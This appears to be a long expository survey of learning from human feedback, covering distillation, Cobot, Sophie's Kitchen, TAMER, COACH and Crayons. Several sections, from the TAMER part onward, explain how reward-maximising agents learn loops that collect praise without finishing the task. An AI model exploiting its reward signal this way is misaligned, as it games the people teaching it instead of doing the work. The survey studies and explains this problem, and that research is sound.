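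Language models similarly write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the text from which they choose the next. The training on sample answers that usually precedes RLHF is behavioural cloning, and the samples seldom show how to recover from a bad start. In RLHF itself, labellers can judge responses that the model wrote, so they see some of its own mistakes.

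The same argument applies to distillation, in which developers train a small language model to copy a larger one. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) states that a learner trained only on the teacher's text suffers from compounding error on long outputs, because it never practises recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the text and the teacher model evaluates it. As *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) explains, the learner then trains on the kind of text it will face when people use it.

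One common version scores each token by comparing the probabilities that the learner and the teacher model give it. If the learner wrote a token to which it had given a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives that token 0.05, the score is the logarithm of 0.05/0.5, or about −2.3, so training makes the learner less likely to write that token there. DAgger's teacher would have supplied a better action instead of a score. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) names MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as models whose training relied on this kind of token-by-token scoring, with several teacher models.

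*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) gives two reasons for not using DAgger directly on language models that carry out long tasks with tools. DAgger has the teacher correct every step, but whether a step was right often becomes clear only later. It also treats the teacher as always correct, but a teacher model makes mistakes. The paper instead proposes SCoRe, in which the teacher model corrects the first error in the learner's attempt and the learner continues from there. SCoRe also filters out the teacher model's own errors automatically.

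Two studies from October 2026 show that evaluating the learner's own text is not always enough. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* tested some researchers' assumption that the learner's mistakes lead to situations so strange that the teacher model's scores become noise. The study let the teacher model take over late in a task, at the points where it disagreed most with an untrained learner. The teacher model could still finish the task from there, and it did better than the learner in every environment. It could evidently handle these situations, so the problem is probably that a score for a single token conveys too little of that ability.

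*Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) found that when the learner's text already contained an error, training could bring the learner closer to the teacher model without making its answers more accurate. The same training did help a weaker learner on an easier test, so the result depends on the learner and the task. One likely reason for the failure is that the teacher model's probabilities describe how the text might continue, and a calculation that contains a wrong figure may well continue to use it. The person who taught the kart, by contrast, always showed how to get back to the middle of the track.

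## People with a reward button: Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen

The person who taught the kart had to know how to steer. Approving or disapproving of what a program does takes less skill, and around the year 2000 researchers began to let ordinary people teach this way. Oettinger had done the same half a century earlier, but the newer programs used reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward normally comes from a fixed rule that a designer has written, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for everything else.

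The obvious way to let a person teach such a program is to give them a button that sends the reward. This assumes that a person gives rewards as a fixed rule would: the same action in the same situation earns the same reward in the first hour and the last, each reward refers to what the program has just done, and praise and blame are opposite ends of one scale. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal observe that most earlier work with human rewards took this for granted, and set out to test it. An earlier agent called Cobot had already run into trouble with part of the assumption.

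### Cobot and its users

LambdaMOO was a text-based virtual world, founded in 1990, whose users typed what they said and what they did, such as hugging someone. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues) describes a software agent that joined in 1999 as if it were another user. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held between five and twenty people. At first it only responded to others. It answered questions about the social life of the room, such as who talked to whom most often, and this made it very popular. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that events directed at Cobot rose from about 3 in every 1,000 to more than 50 after it gained this ability.

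In May 2000 the researchers let Cobot act unprompted. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, bring up a topic in one of four ways, start one of two kinds of "roll call", comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. A roll call was a local word game in which someone announced an opinion, such as being tired of a news story, and everyone who agreed joined in. No designer could write a rule for when these actions would be welcome, so users taught Cobot with the commands "reward" and "punish". Friendly and unfriendly gestures that people already used, such as hugging and spanking, also counted as rewards and punishments, but had less weight.

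Cobot credited any feedback to the last action it had chosen for itself. Suppose that Cobot starts a roll call, and a minute later a user asks it a question, likes the answer and gives it a hug. The hug counts in favour of the roll call, because answering questions was not one of the nine actions. Isbell and colleagues treat such cases as noise in the training, although the user meant the hug and the mistake was Cobot's in crediting it to the wrong action.

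The researchers also had to decide whose feedback Cobot should learn from. They gave it a separate learner for each user, and it chose its actions from a mixture of what it had learned about the people present. They did this partly because users had different tastes. They also wanted training to have a visible effect quickly, before people lost interest, and a single learner would first have had to discover how much depended on which of about 250 people were in the room. Finally, they wanted to stop a few enthusiasts from deciding how Cobot treated everyone. RLHF usually pools its labellers' judgements instead.

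### Who taught Cobot, and what it learned

Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, or about 5%. The feedback came from 254 users, of whom 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One person, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave feedback 594 times.

For most users, Cobot learned almost nothing and chose among the nine actions nearly at random. These users had given too little feedback to reveal a strong preference, and many may not have had one. Cobot did, however, learn clear preferences for a handful of people. For User M, it gave the two roll calls a combined probability of 99%. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room. After User S had given feedback only 69 times, Cobot chose these comments with a probability of 38%, compared with 11% at random. When either user entered the Living Room,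 Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that user's tastes, and it shifted back when they left.

These two users' preferences hardly depended on what else was going on, but some other users' did. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several, or when Cobot repeated an old one. User P followed Cobot to its private room and trained it there, apparently with different preferences than in company. User O would have seemed inconsistent to a learner that kept no record of recent roll calls, because he or she punished the same action at one time and not at another. Cobot's designers had given it that record, so it could begin to learn the difference. Some apparent inconsistency in teachers therefore comes from what the learner leaves out of its description of the situation, much as Winston's program could not learn about a lamp's missing bulb if it had no link for bulbs.

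### When the reward dries up

In ordinary reinforcement learning, average reward rises as the program learns, but Cobot's fell over the five months. If users had been turning against it, punishments would have replaced rewards and the total amount of feedback would have stayed about the same. But that total, which counted both rewards and punishments, also fell.

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, so something they enjoyed in May could bore or irritate them by September. The second is that once Cobot behaved as users wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional lapse. The researchers saw strong evidence for the second explanation in Users M and S, who gave less and less feedback although Cobot had learned what they liked. But this decline would also fit boredom, since users who had tired of Cobot would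 give less feedback too.

Either way, the signal changed over time. An ordinary algorithm treats silence as a reward of zero, so when a contented user stops praising roll calls, it lowers its estimate of their value. Average reward was also useless as a measure of success, because it could fall whether the learner had failed or had finished learning. The researchers instead ranked the nine actions by User M's rewards, compared that ranking with Cobot's learned preferences, and found almost perfect agreement. This shows that Cobot had learned what User M rewarded over the five months, but not whether User M still wanted it at the end.

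### Baking a cake with Sophie

LambdaMOO had no correct behaviour to judge a teacher against, and nobody could run the same five months again. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, at the MIT Media Lab, built a simpler setting for studying how people teach, a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen. A simulated robot, Sophie, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. To bake a cake, it has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object, and it can hold only one thing at a time. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), lists one successful sequence of 28 steps. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the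 attempt and send Sophie back to the start.

The teacher had a vertical bar on the screen. Dragging the mouse up made it green and sent a reward of up to +1, and dragging down made it red and sent a punishment of up to −1. Sophie didn't wait for feedback before carrying on. It learned by a standard method, Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each state. After every action it updates the value:

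new value = old value + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best value in the next state − old value)

Suppose all the values are 0, and Sophie picks up the flour and gets a reward of 1. Ignoring a small fixed penalty for every step, the value of picking up the flour in that state becomes 0.3. The next time Sophie turns towards the shelf and reaches that state, the value of the turn rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, even if the teacher does nothing. So praise for one step spreads to the steps that lead up to it, but only on later attempts.

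The game also let teachers direct a reward at a particular object by clicking on it first. Thomaz included this to see whether people would rather comment on particular things than on the whole scene. The learning algorithm ignored the click, but the teachers didn't know this.

Eighteen people took part, recruited by email on the MIT campus. They weren't trained to teach machines, but they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, probably well above what a random group would report. The researchers told them they could send Sophie feedback but couldn't tell it what to do. Participants played for as long as they liked, then earned between $5 and $10 depending on how far Sophie got by itself. All but one taught it to bake the cake. According to the MIT Media Lab's project summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*, how long this took depended greatly on the strategies they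 used.

### Rewards for what comes next

Many people used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next, although the instructions described rewards as feedback. An object reward meant as feedback should be about the last object Sophie used, but 8 of the 18 people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to that object.

This alone could mean that some players were confused, and a few said in interviews that they hadn't understood what object rewards were for. Thomaz and colleagues therefore looked for a case where an object reward had only one sensible interpretation. When Sophie faces the shelf and the empty bowl or tray is still on it, Sophie has done nothing with that object that deserves praise, so a reward for it can only mean "take this one". Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or tray in that situation. Many said in the interviews that they had tried to guide Sophie towards an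 object, and some said it didn't seem to work.

It could not have worked, because the algorithm credited every reward to the action just completed. Suppose Sophie turns to the shelf, and the teacher, wanting Sophie to pick up the bowl, clicks on it and sends a full reward. The value of turning to the shelf goes up by 0.3, but the value of picking up the bowl doesn't change, so Sophie may well pick up the spoon. As with Cobot's hug, the learner attached a sincere signal to the wrong action, but here the cause was a habit of the teachers and not just bad timing.

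The measurement covers only rewards that people attached to an object. Clicking on a bowl is a lot like pointing at it, so the feature may have encouraged the behaviour it revealed. It is harder to tell whether people also meant ordinary rewards as advice about the next step, because nothing in an ordinary reward shows what it refers to. The sample was also small. Even if these 18 people had been a random sample of the public, 15 out of 18 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 59% to 96%, which is enough to show that the behaviour is common but not how common.

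### More praise than blame

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most people were already giving more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of each session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counted against the researchers' first explanation, that Sophie was earning more praise as it improved.

Thomaz and her colleagues considered several reasons why people gave more reward than punishment. People may have treated Sophie as a social being and sent some rewards to encourage it. They may have felt bad about punishing it. Some players said they believed it would learn better from positive feedback. Punishment may also have seemed to do nothing, because a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react when it is rewarded or punished. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) point out in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* that a teacher who punishes a mistake and sees the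 learner carry on may conclude that it is ignoring her and stop punishing it.

These explanations call for different remedies. If people want to encourage the learner, they need a separate way to do it. When researchers later added a button for encouragement, teachers used the evaluation channel less for that purpose, which suggests that encouragement was at least part of the cause. If people think the learner ignores punishment, the learner should visibly respond to it.

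The habit of rewarding the next action may also have raised the 69.8% figure. A teacher who wants Sophie to take the bowl sends a positive reward, which presumably counts towards the figure although it isn't praise. People used object rewards most at the beginning, so the effect would have been largest in the first quarter, and the case for a positive bias depends on that quarter. The study also didn't measure what share of Sophie's early actions deserved praise. Sophie was acting more or less at random then, so a fair judge would probably have praised well under 70% of its actions, but the size of the bias remains uncertain without that share.

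A teacher's mild preference for praise would do little harm if the learner only compared actions with one another. It is a more serious problem for an agent that adds up reward, because the agent may collect more by repeating a loop of actions than by finishing the task.

### Teachers who study the learner

Cobot had led Thomaz and Breazeal to expect that people would tire of giving feedback. Instead, people gave Sophie more rewards per action over the first three quarters of a session, and by the third quarter many players were rewarding or punishing nearly every action. Over a whole session, they sent an average of 0.77 rewards per action.

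In interviews, many players said that they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping. Several described Sophie as learning in stages, with large improvements all at once. This is a fair description of Q-learning, in which an agent explores almost at random until it fails, starts again, and begins to act on the values it has built up. The players worked this out by watching Sophie. Many also tried the object rewards early on, noticed that they made no difference, and stopped using them.

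Unlike a fixed reward rule, the players changed how they gave rewards as they watched the learner. They gave the least feedback early on, because they had not yet seen it do any good, but Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

Cobot's and Sophie's teachers both seem to have adjusted their effort to what they thought it would achieve, although Cobot's gave less feedback over time and Sophie's gave more. Users M and S had little left to gain once Cobot behaved as they liked, while Sophie's players still had a cake to bake and a payment that depended on it. The rising trend covers only the first three quarters of each session, so Sophie's teachers may also have given less feedback once the job was nearly done. The researchers expected each session to last about 20 to 40 minutes, too short for the boredom that can set in over five months. Some of the analysis covers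 only 13 of the 18 players, because a software error interrupted four and one other failed to teach the task.

### A separate channel for guidance

Metamouse's users had to learn to draw spacers and guide lines because the program couldn't interpret anything else. Thomaz instead changed the learner to suit what people were already trying to do.

She first gave teachers a way to guide Sophie that was separate from reward. A right-click drew a yellow square around an object to direct Sophie's attention to it. Sophie now paused for a second and a half before each action. If the teacher marked an object during the pause, Sophie chose at random among the actions that involved it. Otherwise, Sophie chose as before. Rewards still changed the stored values in the usual way, but teachers could no longer attach a reward to a particular object.

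Thomaz first tried this herself under ideal conditions, training ten agents with guidance and ten without on a slightly simplified task. Guidance cut the actions needed by 39% and failed attempts by 48%. She then compared ordinary players who could give guidance with others who could only send feedback, about 28 people in all. The table shows their averages and those from a later experiment on undoing actions.

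| Average per player | Feedback only | With guidance | Feedback only (online) | With undo (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 | 256 | 224 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Failed attempts before first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 48 | 42 |

With guidance, ordinary players needed 55% fewer actions and had 38% fewer failures. (The online game offered fewer choices at each step, so the two halves of the table are not comparable with each other.)

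Part of the gain comes from separating two meanings that people had been sending through one channel, but the new channel also carries more information. At the start of the game, Sophie faces the shelf with empty hands and can turn left, turn right or pick up any of the five objects. A yellow square around the bowl reduces these seven options to one, picking up the bowl, so at that moment guidance amounts to an instruction. The experiment shows that untrained people can use such a channel well, but not how much of the improvement came from Sophie no longer misreading their rewards.

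### Looking before acting

If teachers adjust to what they believe about the learner, the learner can help by making those beliefs more accurate. Before acting, the next version of Sophie found the actions it currently rated about equally highly and looked for one second at the object each involved. Teachers could then see whether Sophie was unsure what to pick up, as when it looked at the flour, the eggs and the spoon in turn, or had a clear preference, as when it looked straight at the spoon.

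More than 75 people played the game online. Among those who could give guidance, Thomaz compared players who saw this gaze with players whose Sophie waited for the same time before every action. With gaze, 48% of guidance came when Sophie had three or more equally good options, compared with 36% without it. The share that came when Sophie had three or fewer was 79% with gaze and 85% without. (Both counts include moments with exactly three options, so they add up to more than 100%.) Players who saw the gaze were better at helping when Sophie needed it. This result concerns the timing of guidance, not how fast Sophie learned or how often it failed.

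The gaze may also have worked by giving players more time to help. Each glance took a second, so Sophie paused for longer when it was uncertain and had more options to look at. Some of the shift could have come from those extra seconds, even if nobody understood what the glances meant. Thomaz notes that players whose Sophie didn't use gaze still had ample time to give guidance, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A version that paused for just as long without looking at anything would have separated the two explanations.

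### Taking back a mistake

In ordinary Q-learning, punishing an action lowers its value, but this doesn't change the learner's behaviour until it returns to the same state, which may take a long time. Meanwhile, it continues from wherever the mistake left it. Thomaz argued that people who punish an action usually mean both that the action was wrong and that the learner should now put it right.

She therefore had Sophie reverse its last action, where possible, after any punishment stronger than −0.25. For example, it put down eggs it had just picked up, or turned right after turning left. The punishment still lowered the stored value. In an online experiment with 97 players, those whose Sophie could undo its actions had 37% fewer failed attempts. The total number of actions was also 12% lower, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance, so the evidence for faster training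 is much weaker than the evidence for fewer failures.

The change also gave punishment a visible effect, which Thomaz and colleagues had hoped might even out the balance of praise and blame. That would have tested the idea that people avoid punishing a learner that seems to ignore them, but Thomaz compared failures, actions and states visited in the two versions, which doesn't settle the question.

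Whether a learner should undo its action after blame depends on the task. Thomaz also worked with a robot called Leonardo, which learned tasks such as switching on a set of buttons. When Leonardo tried a task and the teacher said "not quite", it kept what it had done so far and waited for her to take it through the missing steps. Sophie went back after a "no", which suited a kitchen where most wrong moves, such as picking up the wrong object, did no lasting harm. Even there, Sophie could not undo using one object on another, and blame for putting the eggs in the oven came too late, because the attempt was already over.

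## TAMER and agents that loop to collect praise

Thomaz gave Sophie's teachers new ways to communicate, but Sophie still added up their rewards as if a fixed rule had produced them. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, built a learner that predicts how a person will react to each possible action and takes the one with the best predicted reaction. When they later used such predictions as rewards for learners that add up reward over time, many of these learners repeated loops of actions that earned praise and never finished the task.

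### Predicting the teacher's reaction

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, called their method TAMER, for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent describes each possible action by a list of features and predicts the teacher's reward as a weighted sum of them, much as Samuel's program scored a board. After each key press it computes

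error = actual reward − predicted reward

and shifts the weights to make the error smaller.

In Tetris, the player fits falling pieces together, and each full row disappears. An action is a final position for a piece, and its features are the changes it makes to the board. Suppose one feature is the number of gaps the piece leaves, with a weight of 0 so far. The agent leaves two gaps and the teacher sends −1. The agent had predicted 0, so the error is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 + 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. Each gap now lowers the predicted reward by 0.2 on any board. A single key press can improve the agent's play on boards it hasn't seen, whereas Sophie stored a separate value for every action in every state.

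If the teacher presses nothing, the weights stay the same. Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent teacher may have stopped watching or may be satisfied. Cobot's algorithm, by contrast, had counted silence as a reward of zero.

People also need time to react. In a second task, mountain car, a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that the teacher's delay was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, and divided the credit accordingly. If a key press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because it began less than 0.2 seconds earlier. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

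TAMER ignores any reward that might come later, because the teacher has already thought about the future. Someone who knows Tetris disapproves of a gap because of the trouble it will cause, so the agent doesn't need to work out the consequences again. TAMER can also try new actions without the random fluctuations that Oettinger's program needed. If the teacher keeps punishing an action, its predicted reward eventually falls below that of another action, and the agent tries that one. But it may never try a good action that the teacher hasn't thought of.

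Nine people trained Tetris agents without being told how the agents learned. Each person trained two agents for practice and then a third, and the results come from the last one. The table compares these agents with programs that had learned Tetris without a teacher.

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
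| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER was far ahead after three games, but the best of the other programs eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER did. Most teachers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The count of three games also excludes the practice the teachers had on their first two agents.

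### A loop that pays better than the goal

A TAMER agent learns which steps the teacher likes but not what they are for, so the teacher has to supervise every part of the task. An agent that valued future reward might learn where the goal is and find its own way there. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied whether people could teach such an agent.

An agent's discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much the agent values future rewards. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its size. Designers of ordinary reinforcement learning programs rarely set γ below 0.9, but Cobot's was 0.7 and Sophie's was 0.75. Knox and Stone noticed that everyone who worked with human rewards had discounted the future unusually heavily, and proposed a reason why this helped.

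Suppose that a teacher wants a robot to walk to a goal five steps away. She sends +1 for each step, and the task ends when the robot arrives. The robot could also walk in a loop of three steps that brings it back to where it started. She approves of the first two steps and disapproves of the third, so the loop earns +1, +1 and −1. With γ = 0.99, the two choices are worth

goal path = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9

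endless loop = (1 + 0.99 − 0.99²) / (1 − 0.99³) ≈ 34

The division in the second line adds up all the future rounds, each counting for 0.99³ times the one before. An agent that maximises this sum will walk in the loop forever. The table shows how the agent's choice depends on γ. Its last column covers a remedy discussed later, in which the robot returns to the start after each arrival and keeps earning rewards.

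| Discount factor γ | Goal path, then the task ends | Endless loop | Goal path, then start again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 34 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | unlimited | unlimited |

With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward. It values the first step of the loop as highly as the first step towards the goal, but it gives no value to repeating the loop, and it will avoid the step that earns −1 if it predicts a higher reward for another action. With γ = 0.99, the teacher would have to give a reward of over 31 for the last step to make the goal worth more than the loop. With γ = 1, no finite reward would be enough.

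Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had named this the "positive circuits" problem. Other researchers had described such loops in the 1990s, in programs that received bonuses for progress, but Knox and Stone connected the loops with people's tendency to praise more than they blame. In their earlier studies, 45 of 46 teachers had given more praise than blame, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game. A bias towards praise makes a loop more likely to produce a positive total reward, but a loop can do so without it. The teacher in the example sends +1 for a right step and −1 for a wrong one, and her loop has a positive total because it contains more right steps than wrong ones.

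### Varying the discount factor

Knox and Stone first took the reward predictions that TAMER had learned from 19 people in the mountain car task and had a reinforcement learning program maximise them with different discount factors (γ). With γ = 0.99, the car failed to reach the top of the hill under 18 of the 19 teachers' predictions, and with γ = 1 it failed under all of them. Yet for every teacher, the program collected more predicted praise per attempt with γ = 1 than with γ = 0.

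These people had taught short-sighted agents, and might have taught far-sighted ones differently. Knox and Stone therefore recruited new teachers online to guide a robot through a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Training ended after the robot reached the goal five times or took 300 steps. The robot's algorithm, VI-TAMER, predicted the teacher's reward as TAMER does, then recalculated the long-term value of every square about 40 times per step. Like RLHF, it combined a model of human judgements with a learner trained to score well on that model.

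The robots did worse as the discount factor, γ, rose from 0 to 1. Of the 42 teachers whose results counted, 35 created at least one loop that a robot could repeat for positive total reward, including half of those who gave more blame than praise. The teachers also adapted to the robot. All of those whose robots had a γ of 0 gave more praise than blame, while most of those whose robots had a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more blame. One teacher, whose robot had a γ of 0.9, complained that it responded only to the punishment key. At each discount factor, the robots whose teachers had the highest ratios of praise to blame never reached the goal.

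### When far-sighted learning worked

In the worked example, the loop is worth more than the goal path only because the rewards stop at the goal. Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with 107 people and a task that did not end. When the robot reached the goal, it went back to the start, and later rewards still counted towards the value of earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 robots now reached the goal five times within the limit, compared with 14 of 20 with γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 with γ = 1. The differences among the discount factors below 1 were small enough to be due to chance.

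The far-sighted robots had evidently learned something about where the goal was, as well as which steps to take. Knox and Stone started the 19 successful robots with γ = 0.99 from each of ten squares off the best route, and 18 of them reached the goal every time. When an obstacle blocked the best route, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one of the 14 successful robots with γ = 0.9 did so, and none with a lower γ did.

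This success depended on a grid small enough for the robot to recalculate every square. In larger tasks, a program usually has to update mainly the situations close to its current one. When Knox and Stone gave the robot an algorithm of this kind, the median time to its first arrival rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspected that praise was again the cause. Every square began with a value of 0, so the squares where the teacher had praised the robot had higher values than those it had never reached, and it stayed near them.

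In a version of the task that ended at either a goal or a pit, this weaker algorithm reached the goal ten times more often than the thorough one. Knox and Stone thought the weaker algorithm was probably worse at finding the loops. They advised designers to use short-sighted learning for practical applications and to treat tasks as unending in research on far-sighted learning.

### Reward as a message

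Knox and Stone changed how the agent valued reward. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Mark Ho, Michael Littman, Fiery Cushman and Joseph Austerweil asked what people mean by a reward. A reward may be an incentive that the teacher expects the learner to maximize, or it may be a message that an action was right, in which case the learner gains nothing by hearing it again.

Teachers who think of rewards as incentives should avoid giving a loop of actions a positive total reward, because the agent could repeat the loop to collect more. Teachers who think of rewards as messages have no reason to consider the total, and TAMER suits them because each reward affects only the predictions for similar actions.

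Ho's *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback* reports experiments in which people online trained a cartoon dog to walk to a house while staying on a path around a garden. After each step, the teacher responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single steps, each by a different dog. Ho added up the feedback a dog would receive for following the path almost to the house and cutting back through the garden to the start. The total for this six-step loop was +1.20 on average, and it was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

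When Ho asked these teachers, 92% said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. They knew what a reward-seeking dog would want, but they did not take it into account when they gave feedback. Those who owned dogs were no better at avoiding loops.

About half of the 39 teachers praised steps in the right direction and punished other steps. But 17 praised the dog for staying on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. A dog could keep collecting praise from these teachers by walking back and forth. Knox and Stone's remedy of making the task unending would do little to prevent this, because walking back and forth may earn as much praise per step as walking to the house.

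Loops were less common when people watched one dog improve over several days. In that setting, 24 of 37 people gave feedback that added up to a net reward for repeating the loop, as did 21 of 41 after the dog had performed perfectly for seven days. Judgements of isolated steps therefore exaggerate the problem, though more than half of the teachers still created such a loop.

The dogs in these experiments followed a script, but Ho next gave 118 people dogs that learned. Some dogs treated feedback as a message about what to do, others maximised reward, and all of them made a random move one time in five. The dogs that maximised reward did worse, and some of them exploited loops, but their teachers went on rewarding the same steps. When Ho repeated the experiment without the random moves, many teachers noticed the exploitation, and several wrote that the dog was trying to get more rewards out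 of them. They rewarded the steps along the path less, until the dog gained nothing by looping and went to the house.

In this last experiment, all 31 people whose dog used the simplest message-reading method achieved at least one perfect day. So did 21 of the 30 whose dog planned ahead to maximise reward. Only 2 of 30 managed it with a dog that maximised reward but started with high reward estimates for every action, and so kept trying new ones. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later made their conclusion the title of an article, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. The experiments support this as a description of how people start out, but they also show that many people can switch to using incentives if the learner's behaviour makes it clear that it is maximising reward.

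### COACH and feedback relative to current behaviour

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people's feedback on an action depends on how the learner behaved earlier, which it shouldn't if it only indicates whether the action is right. They had people train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, some people saw their dog walk straight through the green squares, others saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and others saw it take the best route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route.

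People rated the first step of the roundabout route on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 from people whose dog had previously crossed the green squares, −18.3 from those whose dog had already been taking the roundabout route, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been taking the best one. Individual responses varied widely, but on average people praised the step when it was an improvement and criticized it when it was a lapse or a failure to improve. Knox and Stone had suspected in 2009 that teachers raise their standards, and had chosen a way of updating TAMER's predictions that could follow such changes, but TAMER still treated each signal as a measure of the action alone.

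MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback is closer to what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the learner currently does

Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. While the learner nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about +5, and a teacher would praise it. That advantage falls to about −5 when the learner nearly always takes the best action, and the teacher would then punish the middle one. Once the learner always takes the best action, that action's advantage is 0, so the teacher stops praising it. This would also explain why Users M and S gave Cobot less feedback after it had learned what they liked.

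Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), adjusts the agent's behavior without predicting the teacher's reward. Praise makes the agent more likely to repeat what it has just done, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Stronger signals cause larger changes.

COACH avoids a failure that MacGlashan and colleagues produced in TAMER. They used many rapid rewards to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it moved forward. If TAMER has learned to predict a reward of 5 for staying and receives 1, it lowers its prediction, and the predicted reward for moving forward may now be higher. In COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

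With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, using camera images and making a decision every 33 milliseconds. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined several skills. For one of these two, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then sent a special +4 reward that strengthened the whole sequence. TAMER couldn't learn from this because it applies a reward only to actions from the last fraction of a second. The trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that COACH was designed to support, so the comparison doesn't show how well ordinary users would do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

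If teachers gave feedback in proportion to advantage, an agent would stop receiving praise once it had settled into a loop, because its behaviour there would no longer be better than usual. Ho's experiments suggest that people only partly follow this pattern. Over the seven days on which the scripted dog was perfect, 17 of 41 teachers significantly reduced their rewards, and only three stopped them altogether.

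In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined how COACH copes with teachers who reward the immediate result of an action, teachers who send 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one, and teachers who judge advantage. They found that the original COACH could learn inferior behaviour from all three, and proved that a modified version converges for each, provided the teacher is consistent. In the proof for teachers who send 1 or 0, however, the best possible result is an endless series of 1s. If the feedback stops at the goal, as in the worked example, the loop earns 1, 1 and 0 each time round and, with γ = 0.99, is worth about 67, while the goal path is still worth 4.9.

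## Interactive machine learning and teachers whose judgements shift

The proof for the modified COACH assumes a consistent teacher, but the people who trained virtual dogs judged the same step differently depending on what the dog had done before. People who label examples change their judgements in similar ways when they see what the learner gets wrong, reconsider what they want, or find that their circumstances have changed. These shifts are easiest to observe in interactive machine learning, where a program retrains within seconds of each lesson and the teacher responds to the result. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University brought the term into research on human-computer interaction in 2003, with a program called Crayons.

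### Crayons

A program that tracks a hand on camera has to decide which pixels in each image are skin. Fails and Olsen, in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, write that adjusting such a classifier manually can take weeks or months, and that most interface designers lack the knowledge to do it. With their tool, Crayons, the designer instead paints a few strokes on a photograph with a "skin" crayon and a few with a "background" crayon. Crayons learns from the painted pixels, classifies the rest, and shows the result as a transparent layer of colour over the photograph. The designer paints over whatever looks wrong, and Crayons trains again.

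In one example, the first classifier labelled much of the hand as background, so the user painted more skin in those places. The second classifier labelled most of the hand correctly but also labelled some of the background as skin. Another round of painting corrected this.

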